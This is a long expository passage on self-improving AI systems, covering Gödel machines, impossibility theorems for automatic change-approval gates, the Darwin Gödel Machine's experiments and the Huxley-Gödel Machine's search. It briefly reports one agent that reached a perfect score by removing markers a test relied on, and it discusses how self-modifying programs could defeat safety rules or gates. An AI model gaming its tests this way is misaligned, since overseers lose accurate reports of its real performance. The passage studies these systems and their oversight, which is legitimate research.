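Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, gives a theory S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But S proves that Peano arithmetic contains a proof of 0 = 1, and there is no such proof.

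Suppose a Gödel machine reasons in S and can run forever. It has one chance to choose between a certain 1 point and a gamble. To gamble, it must switch to a program that searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and earns 10 points if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. S proves that the program will succeed, so it also proves that switching is worth 10 points and keeping the current program is worth 1, which is a target theorem. The machine switches, searches forever and gets nothing.

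This example depends on the machine's unlimited life. S proves that the search will eventually succeed, but not by when. For any particular number of steps, S can also prove by calculation that the search hasn't succeeded yet. If S's axioms limited the machine's life to 10^15 steps, S would prove that the gamble is worthless.

Consistency is enough when every target theorem can be checked by a finite calculation from true axioms. If the system proved a false theorem of this kind, it could also do the calculation and prove the negation, so it would be inconsistent. Designers can make the theorems checkable in this way by giving the machine a known lifetime and a correct, computable description of its hardware and its world. But Schmidhuber states his theorem for any utility function that can be written formally and allows the lifetime to be unknown, so the general theorem requires soundness.

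Axioms about the world may also be consistent at first and become inconsistent later. For example, an axiom that a lever always pays out causes no contradiction until the machine pulls the lever and gets nothing. The instruction state2theorem then adds this observation to the proof as a theorem, and from the resulting contradiction the machine can prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms reduce this danger, because an unlikely event doesn't contradict a statement that it was unlikely. But the probabilities can still be wrong, and then the machine may make bad rewrites without ever reaching a contradiction.

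### Improvements without a proof

A sound proof system leaves some true statements unproved. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every possible rewrite whether it is an improvement.

This doesn't make any particular improvement unprovable. A programmer can often prove in a page that a faster subroutine gives the same results as the old one. Where no proof exists, the machine cannot make the improvement, which Schmidhuber defends by saying that "humans cannot do much either".

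That comparison with humans is open to dispute, because a rewrite with no proof in the machine's system may still have one elsewhere. In the Löbian obstacle, for example, a parent that reasons in T can't prove that its copy's proofs are trustworthy, but a programmer who believes T is sound can go through lines 1 to 5 and approve the copy. The programmer could also add the soundness of T to the parent's axioms, and the parent could then approve a successor that reasons in T. The parent couldn't have justified this addition by its own proofs.

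Schmidhuber could reply that the programmer's reasoning also follows some formal system, with limits of its own. Even then, those limits need not match the machine's, so a person could still help a machine that is stuck. Schmidhuber himself says we do not know whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines. People also adopt many changes without a proof, on weaker evidence.

### Can any automatic gate do better?

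A self-improving system needs a procedure for accepting or rejecting proposed changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call this procedure a gate in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. A gate may be a proof checker, a set of tests or an automated reviewer. They ask whether it can be both sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them.

In their main example, a program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and prints 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the present program p scores 0. Someone who has the gate's code can write a program q that works as follows:

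1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q prints 1.

If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p, and if it rejects q, it has missed an improvement. q has to refer to its own code, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

The theorem assumes that the gate is a program that always stops, and that proposed programs may run for any length of time and may contain the gate. It also assumes that a program's score depends only on what the program computes, and that at least two different scores are possible. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs a program that defeats a given gate. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

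Several changes to the gate don't help:

- **Searching instead of judging.** A program might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The list can begin with a program that is good exactly when the search doesn't choose it, followed by nothing but copies of p.
- **Random choices.** If a gate erred with a probability of at most 1/3 on every proposal, an ordinary program could try all its possible coin tosses and follow the more likely answer. That program would be a gate that never errs, which the theorem rules out.
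- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

A gate that relies on a human reviewer isn't a program in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The reviewer may still get some cases wrong.

The impossibility no longer holds when running time is limited. Suppose the score counts only what a program does in its first 1,000 steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a fixed time. The gate can then run every proposal and choose one that scores higher, if one exists. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the gate within its 1,000 steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

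### When the limited score rises and the true score falls

The guarantee now covers only the score with the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how far that score can diverge from the true score. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but always just after the time limit. Each round, an update makes one slow solution fast enough to meet the limit and breaks another.

| Update | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
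|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because it doesn't detect the loss of slow solutions. Nobody is trying to deceive it, and none of the programs refers to it. The construction shows that drift is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

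A Gödel machine doesn't have this weakness, because its proofs concern the utility function itself, not a test with a time limit. Moser and colleagues treat it as a gate that accepts only updates with a proof. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but they show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every update that has a proof, but no program can list every real improvement, because it would have to recognise all the programs that score 0, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of proven updates would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

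This gives a precise meaning to the claim that requiring proof makes a machine conservative, but the missed improvements may not be ones that anybody wants. The score in the theorem also ignores speed, so making a subroutine twice as fast does not change it, even though that is a typical improvement for a Gödel machine.

### A claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, define an "introspective" program as one that repeatedly reads its own source code, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version, which runs next. They conjecture that a system needs this ability to keep improving itself without outside help, and they think current language models have it only in part.

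One of their theorems states that such a program must contain a complete description of itself. It assumes that the program is finite, gets no part of its own code from outside, and can compute any edit to any part of itself. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, because a program that can output itself with any chosen edit can also make no edit and output its complete code.

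According to another theorem, an introspective program can turn into any other program. The proof uses a modifier that goes through all possible programs and an evaluator that accepts everything. But the definitions require each program to use its own modifier and evaluator. A program whose modifier never changes anything stays the same forever, so the theorem is not true of every introspective program. Zhang and colleagues infer from the theorem that no safety rule in a program's source code is secure against the program itself, but this holds only for programs with a suitable modifier.

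They then prove an equivalence with the Gödel machine. To do so, they replace the evaluator with a checker for target theorems and the modifier with a search for proofs of those theorems, and add Schmidhuber's axioms and utility function. The resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order, which isn't surprising because it now has all of the Gödel machine's essential parts. The proof doesn't show that a program that evaluates itself by simulation has any of the Gödel machine's guarantees.

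Zhang and colleagues also apply the Global Optimality Theorem to their program. They assume that the axioms are consistent and argue that every proved comparison is therefore true, but the system S is a counterexample to that inference. On the Löbian obstacle, they say their construction needs only approximate trust in a successor over the T simulated steps. But the version equivalent to a Gödel machine has to prove theorems about utility over its whole lifetime, so it faces the same obstacle.

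### Keeping the checker fixed

Much of the trouble comes from letting a machine replace the part of itself that decides which changes are acceptable. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies a learner that keeps this part fixed. The learner asks a teacher yes-or-no questions to learn an unknown rule, and it may rewrite its procedure for choosing questions. Lu asks when the learner can stop consulting the teacher and still be guaranteed to answer every future question correctly.

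The theorem makes strong assumptions. The right answer is "yes" when an odd number of certain features are present, and the learner knows a finite list of features but not which ones count. The teacher never makes a mistake. The learner also receives a set of r inputs whose feature patterns can be combined to produce all the others. It then needs at most r questions, and no learner can guarantee success with fewer.

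For example, let the features of a number be its last three binary digits. Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the answers are no, yes and yes. The rule could be "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" or "the third digit from the right is 1". The question about 6 was useless, because its answer followed from the other two. A question about 1 would have shown which rule was correct.

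The fixed part of the learner is a guard that passes on a question only if its answer doesn't already follow from earlier answers. If the question chooser keeps proposing useless questions, the guard takes one from the supplied inputs instead. The guarantee therefore holds however badly the learner rewrites its question chooser. The learner never has to prove that a new version is trustworthy, but it can't improve the guard, and the designers have to establish that the guard works. Schmidhuber wanted no such fixed part, because the learner could never remove any slowness in it.

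In Lu's experiments, a learner that asked the teacher about the supplied inputs found an exactly correct rule in every trial. A learner without those inputs might stop asking when its predictions stop changing. In one setting, where a tenth of the inputs came from the full range of possible patterns and the rest from a narrower set, a learner using this method stopped too early in 193 of 600 trials, with an error rate still above 2%. The experiments used simple artificial rules and no language models.

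The machine can't always find the supplied inputs itself, because no algorithm can find a suitable set for every program that computes features, even just one feature. That feature might be absent from every input up to some enormous number and present afterwards, depending on whether some other program ever stops. An algorithm that always found a suitable set would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

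Lu proves that a self-revising system can decide only what was already computable from the resources available to it, however many times it replaces its own improver. The theorem assumes that each revision is itself computable from those resources, and it covers the Gödel machine when its proof search and its access to the world meet this condition. The theorem doesn't limit how much faster the system can become, but a machine can't escape the limit set by Rice's theorem by first rewriting itself into a better judge of rewrites. It would need information from outside, such as a new axiom that someone else has reason to believe.

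## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the case for testing rewrites

Test results can give a self-improving machine information it couldn't work out by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on them instead of proofs. It begins with a simple coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold (the code, tools and prompts that let the model read files, change them and run commands). The agent edits its own scaffold, and a separate program tests each new version.

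### Changes that nobody can prove useful

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Wu and colleagues do, that most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial in practice. Even a tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was built for another kind of project.

For example, the DGM's original agent could only view whole files, and one of the DGM's rewrites let it also view specific lines. A theorem prover could easily show that the new tool returns lines 2 to 4 when the agent asks for them, but not that a given language model solves more tasks with it. Running the agent on 60 tasks gives a rough estimate of whether the tool helps, for about $350.

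Testing also avoids the Löbian obstacle. The parent agent doesn't have to trust its successor's reasoning, because the outside program checks only whether the successor solves the tasks.

The method needs tasks that a system can attempt repeatedly. Coding tasks are ideal, because a computer can restore the files after each attempt and run many agents in parallel. By contrast, Schmidhuber's robot that searches for petrol has a single lifetime, and every test uses up part of it.

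### Earlier systems that kept what worked

Schmidhuber had worked on the one-life case before he turned to proofs. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that saves the old version of anything it changes in its policy. From time to time, it works out how much reward per step it has earned since each change. The changes may stay only if

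R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Here R(t) is the total reward by the current step t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes. For example, suppose a learner has earned 100 points in 1,000 steps, or 0.1 per step. Since a change at step 400, it has earned 80 points in 600 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Since another change at step 800, it has earned 20 points in 200 steps, or 0.1 per step. The learner undoes the second change and keeps the first.

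An early change gets credit for later successes it made possible, which a quick test would miss. But the learner has only one history to judge from, so if the tasks happen to become easier after a change, the change will probably survive whether or not it helped. Schmidhuber and his co-authors also don't guarantee any speed of improvement, which depends on the environment and on the actions available at the start.

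Random changes to a program usually break it, but language models can suggest sensible ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits agents based on these models with finally making self-rewriting solvers feasible.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran this "improver" on its own code, and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. With GPT-4, scores on fresh examples of a hard algorithmic problem rose over one to three rounds. One improved version also did well on problems it hadn't been optimised for. On 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. With the weaker models GPT-3.5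 and Mixtral, the procedure made the results worse.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can overwrite its own code while running, including the code that decides what to rewrite. Despite its name, the system relies on feedback from tasks rather than proofs. Using GPT-3.5, it scored 64.2% on a set of multilingual maths problems, compared with 53.4% for a method in which a fixed agent designs other agents. On difficult science questions, the scores were 34.9% and 34.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

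The closest forerunner of the DGM appeared a month before it. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let the best agent so far edit its own code in each round. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the score on 50 software tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14.

To choose the best agent, Robeyns and his co-authors gave the test score a weight of one half, and low cost and high speed a quarter each. An agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets 0.5, the same as one that solves every task but takes just under five minutes and spends just under ten dollars on each.

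They found little improvement on maths and science questions, where o3-mini, one of the models in the system, already scored 87% and 79% without a scaffold. They suspect some of the added steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### One iteration of the DGM

The DGM keeps an archive of all working agents found so far, starting with only the original one. Each iteration produces one new agent in five steps.

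1. The outer program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the attempted solution and the test results. It then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests the resulting child.
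5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

The o1 model's input also includes the benchmark's hidden tests, which the coding agent never receives while it works on a task. Answers could therefore leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that would help with any project, and they found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

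The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass the hidden tests. The DGM tests new agents in stages to save money:

- Every agent attempts 10 tasks, which mainly check whether it can still edit code.
- An agent that passes this check attempts another 50.
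- If it solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, so testing 80 agents on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. With staged testing, the whole run cost about $22,000.

### Choosing a parent

If the DGM always edited its best agent, it would neglect agents that score lower now but might lead to better ones. If it chose at random, it would waste much of its time on poor agents. It therefore gives every agent the weight

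w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the calculation looks like this:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
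| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 7% |

The first factor strongly favours high scores. The second stops the DGM from endlessly returning to the same agent. Once an agent with a score of 0.5 has ten working children, its weight is 0.045, slightly below that of a childless agent with a score of 0.2.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected, unless its score is perfect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any path to improvement remains possible, given enough computing power. Like the guarantee for Levin search, this one may require an enormous amount of time. It also assumes that the language model would eventually suggest the necessary edits.

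Keeping weaker agents mattered in the experiment. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A program that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

### From 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from 2024, both edited the agents and solved the tasks. The original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best new one 50.0%, or 100 out of 200. The best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had checked was OpenHands, which people had designed. With the same model, it solved 51.0% of the same tasks, two more than the DGM's best agent.

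They also ran it for 80 iterations on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Claude again edited the agents, but the cheaper o3-mini solved the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to compare agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the search picked the winner by its score on the 50 exercises, which was partly luck.

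Most of the new features would be familiar to programmers. The original agent could only replace whole files, and the DGM gave it a tool that replaces one piece of text if that text occurs exactly once in the file. Another addition checks whether a proposed solution changes anything apart from test files. If it doesn't, the agent restores the project and starts again, for up to three attempts in total. A later version generates several solutions and uses a language model to choose between them.

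The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the full benchmark's twelve projects: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation generator Sphinx, and 22 from the astronomy package Astropy. A feature that happens to suit Django could therefore raise the score a lot, so the agent's performance elsewhere is important.

### Does the agent need to edit itself?

Unlike a simpler search, the DGM has improved agents do the editing and keeps old agents in an archive. Zhang and colleagues removed these features one at a time. They also tried a greedy version that always edits the agent with the best score, much as Robeyns and colleagues had done.

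| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress without an archive, because one bad edit held back everything after it. The archive therefore seems essential, though the greedy version, which used it only to find the best agent, still got fairly far.

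Self-editing made less difference. When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full DGM's gain. A fixed editor could therefore produce most of the improvement, and the remaining 11 points are the evidence that better agents also make better editors. Zhang and colleagues report that progress with the fixed editor slowed early, so the gap might have widened in a longer run.

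A further result supports self-editing more directly. Of the 80 agents that the full DGM produced on SWE-bench, 41 (about 51%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (about 33%) when the original agent did the editing.

The versions in these comparisons ran for the same number of iterations, but the full DGM cost more. A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 without self-editing or without the archive. Much of the difference probably comes from testing, since agents that fail the first 10 tasks don't attempt the other 50. With another $12,000, the version without self-editing could have tried many more changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates, but they didn't run the cheaper one for longer to see whether it would catch up.

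The final agents also cost more to use than the original, partly because they make several attempts at each task. Some of the rise in the score therefore comes from spending more on each answer. The DGM's selection formula does not include this cost, unlike the measure Robeyns and colleagues used.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, where testing an agent on 60 exercises costs only $5. The mean score was 40.7% and the standard deviation was 2.3 points, which matches scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50 exercises. So the method works repeatedly on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeat runs on SWE-bench, and some of the smaller differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

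### Other models and other tasks

If the DGM had only found tricks for one model or one set of tasks, its agents should lose their advantage elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model, the benchmark or the programming language without editing the agents further.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Model | Original agent | DGM's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
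| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent improved on the original agent by even more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in its development. The newer model did no better than the old one in the original scaffold, but much better in the DGM's. The agent also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent that the DGM had developed for that benchmark. This is good evidence that its features are useful beyond Django.

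The Polyglot agent transferred poorly to other models. It gained 16.5 points with o3-mini but only a little over one point with either version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but such small gains are weak evidence. The results fit better with the idea that the new scaffold mainly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

The choice of model also mattered more than the scaffold on Polyglot. The original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the DGM's agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini after 80 iterations of self-improvement. Changing the model would therefore have raised the score slightly more than the search did.

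Transfer between programming languages was better. In one experiment, the DGM developed an agent using only Python exercises. This agent did about as well on other languages as one developed on all six, and much better than the original agent.

### What stayed fixed

The DGM edits a much smaller part of itself than a Gödel machine could. It never changes the language model's parameters, the benchmark, the diagnosis prompt, the rules of the archive or the formula for choosing parents. In the released code, the search is in a separate file from the agent's program and tools.

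The agent could in principle edit the search too, since it is ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because testing whether a new selection formula is better than the old one would mean running a whole search with each, and a search on SWE-bench costs around $22,000. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, that makes the modification procedure editable.

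The fixed outer program has the same advantage as the guard in Lu's learner. An agent can't rewrite the program to lower the standard for joining the archive, but it can still affect what the tests measure. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a test relied on.

### What goes with the proof

Without a proof, the DGM has to run a new agent to learn anything about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the released code comes with a warning that model-written programs may behave destructively. For a system that controls a power station, running a bad version even once might cause unacceptable harm.

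Unlike a target theorem, a test score doesn't take later rewrites into account, so the DGM has to assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving its own code. Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, treats this as shown by the results in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The assumption is plausible because editing a scaffold is itself a coding task, but fixing a particular fault described in a bug report is different from finding changes that help with tasks the agent hasn't seen.

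The DGM can manage with weaker evidence because it can recover from its mistakes. A Gödel machine may overwrite its only copy of itself, so it needs a proof before it makes a change. After a bad edit, the DGM still has the parent and has lost only the time and compute spent making and testing the child. This ability to go back is the best argument for dropping the proof, because it lets a system try changes that are merely promising, as most useful changes to a scaffold are.

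### How far models have moved on

By early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) gives 95% for Claude Fable 5, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026). Later self-improving agents have also outscored the DGM. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists one that scores 93.3% on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model.

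OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a specific function name that the task doesn't give, so they reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that recent models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which they must have seen in training.

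The four tasks that OpenAI uses to illustrate this last problem are all among the DGM's 200. OpenAI tested newer models than the DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may not have memorized the answers. The original agent used the same model as the later ones and solved only 20% of the tasks, so memorization alone can't explain the rise to 50%, although a better scaffold might help a model use what it has memorized.

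The faults do affect the newest scores. A model that scores 95% fails about 25 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may well have seen some of the answers. But Claude Fable 5 also scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which OpenAI found much less sign that models had seen the answers, so most of the progress since the DGM's experiments is real.

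Scaffolds may still matter with these stronger models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test results, reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after upgrades to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on text length. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffold, because all three changed together. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make some scaffolding unnecessary. The DGM's check for empty solutions, for example, is of little use to a model that almost never submits one. They do not expect the same of components such as external memory or advanced tools.

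## Does a higher test score make a better self-improver?

The DGM chooses parents largely by their scores on coding tasks, but a parent's purpose is to produce good children. Zhang and colleagues assume that higher-scoring agents produce better children, because editing an agent is itself a coding task. This may not hold for other kinds of tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent could become better at writing poetry without becoming better at editing its own code.

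Even for coding agents, the argument applies to only part of the work. In the DGM, o1 proposes the changes and the parent agent only implements them. A parent that codes better may therefore produce more children that run, without the proposed changes becoming any more useful.

### What the DGM's logs show

The public logs of the DGM's SWE-bench runs fit this division of labour. Self-editing produced more working agents than having the original agent make every edit, and Rong He (2026) shows in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that the gap widened over time. With self-editing, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made the edits, the share fell from 42% to 23%. The original agent apparently had more trouble editing the code as it became less like its own.

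But higher-scoring parents didn't make more valuable edits. For each additional point in a parent's score, the change from parent to child was 0.15 points lower, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.02. A parent that scores well by luck tends to have children that seem worse, so Rong He measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the change on the other half.

The average edit raised the score by only 1.1 points. Of the 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Edits also did not particularly help with the failures that prompted them. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that o1 had diagnosed, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

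The DGM's score could still rise from 20% to 50% because the edits' effects varied a lot and the archive kept the good edits. Suppose four edits change an agent's score by −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. Their average effect is zero, but a search that continues from the best child gains 6 points. Five such rounds would raise the score from 20% to 50%.

Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effects averaged zero and varied as much as those in the logs. The median best score was 51%, about the same as the DGM's actual 50%. When the original agent was the only editor, the simulation gave 44% and the real run reached 39%. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so the result doesn't prove that the real edits had no average effect, but it does make the rise to 50% weak evidence of a better improver.

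A diagnosis can help in other systems. In a controlled experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, Rong He found that an editor fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw another from the same category. But fixing that question did not reliably improve results on new ones.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

If an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its children will do, a search can judge the agent by how its descendants have done so far. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, use this idea in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates agents by their clade metaproductivity, where "clade" is the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

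*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains the change by the poor match between an agent's success rate and what its descendants achieve. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested whether current results identify the agents with the most potential for improvement. They did so more than 55% of the time on coding tasks, but on general tasks they fell below the 25% expected from random choice. The DGM's assumption therefore seems to hold best on coding, where its designers applied it, though even there it often fails.

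HGM estimates clade metaproductivity (CMP) by adding up all the test results in a clade:

CMP(a) = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade).

The clade includes agent a itself. The estimate can reverse the order of two agents, as in this example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own results | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| First child | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second child | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
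| Whole clade | 9 of 30 (30%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

Between these two, the DGM's formula would choose A about 73% of the time, because A has the higher score and both have two children. HGM would choose B about 98% of the time.

### How HGM searches

The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks. HGM runs one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures. At every step it either creates a new agent or tests an existing one:

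1. It creates an agent if N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of test results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and ten agents, it waits for 100 results before it creates the eleventh, and for 121 before the twelfth.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for every agent from the distribution Beta(1 + clade successes, 1 + clade failures). The agent with the highest number edits itself.
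3. To choose an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own successes and failures. The winner attempts one more task.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, such as the 5th percentile of its Beta distribution.

Statisticians call the random draws Thompson sampling. Draws for a clade with many results stay close to its success rate, while draws for a clade with few results vary widely, so little-tested agents still have a chance of being picked. The cautious estimate in the last step prevents an agent from being chosen because of a few lucky results. The 5th percentile is 47% for an agent that has solved three out of three tasks and about 73% for one that has solved 80 out of 100.

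A new child has no results, so its first number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever its edit did. HGM learns which lineages are promising but does not estimate the value of an untested edit.

### What the theorem assumes

The pooled success rate is a proxy for an agent's ideal value. If only the final agent matters, this value is the expected true score of the member of the agent's clade that the search would eventually choose. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that an oracle, a device that always gives this value correctly, would be enough to implement a Gödel machine within the search budget.

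Like a target theorem, the oracle's values account for the effects of all later rewrites. A machine with the oracle could therefore accept the rewrite with the higher value without a proof.

Iacob and colleagues set out four conditions for the theorem:

- Only the agent chosen at the end counts. Results along the way guide the search but earn no reward.
- Each test ends in success or failure, and an agent's probability of success on a given task never changes.
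- Consulting the oracle, or finding a proof, uses none of the budget.
- Creating and testing agents does use the budget, which someone has fixed from outside.

The first condition excludes many of the problems the original Gödel machine was designed for. Schmidhuber's examples include a robot that has to find petrol throughout its life and a reward of 1/t for settling Goldbach's conjecture, which shrinks with every step of delay. The third condition leaves out the computation needed to find a proof, which is the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine.

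The oracle is also as unattainable as the proofs it replaces, because it would have to give the expected outcome of a search that hasn't happened yet. HGM can use only the pooled rate, which can differ greatly from the ideal value. Suppose one clade has three agents with true success rates of 10%, 10% and 70%, and another has three at 40%. If every agent is tested equally often, the pooled rates are 30% and 40%, even though the first clade contains the better final agent.

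HGM's testing rule reduces this error by giving more tests to agents that do well, though it can't help with a descendant that doesn't exist yet. If the two weak agents have had 10 tests each and the strong one 100, the first clade will have about 72 successes in 120 tests, or 60%.

The theorem sets no limit on how much a search loses by using the estimate, so HGM has no guarantee that any particular rewrite is an improvement. HGM does keep the Global Optimality Theorem's principle that a rewrite's value includes the value of the rewrites it makes possible. Designers can therefore try to estimate the value of those later rewrites, which the DGM's formula largely ignores.

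### HGM's results and costs

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a score of 56.7% for HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The DGM scored 50% with a different model on 200 tasks, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much better HGM searches.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran HGM with the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. The search created 24 agents and used 200 task attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3%, a gain of three tasks out of 60, in 93 hours on eight H100 processors. On Polyglot, it rose from 50.8% to 77.9% in 44 hours. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and tested around 40 working agents on 60 tasks each, or roughly 2,400 attempts. HGM used far fewer attempts, but the different model and hardware may also have contributed to its shorter running time.

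*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* compares selection rules more closely. It ran each rule 12 times with the same total number of test attempts, then scored the resulting agents on tasks that the search had not used. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

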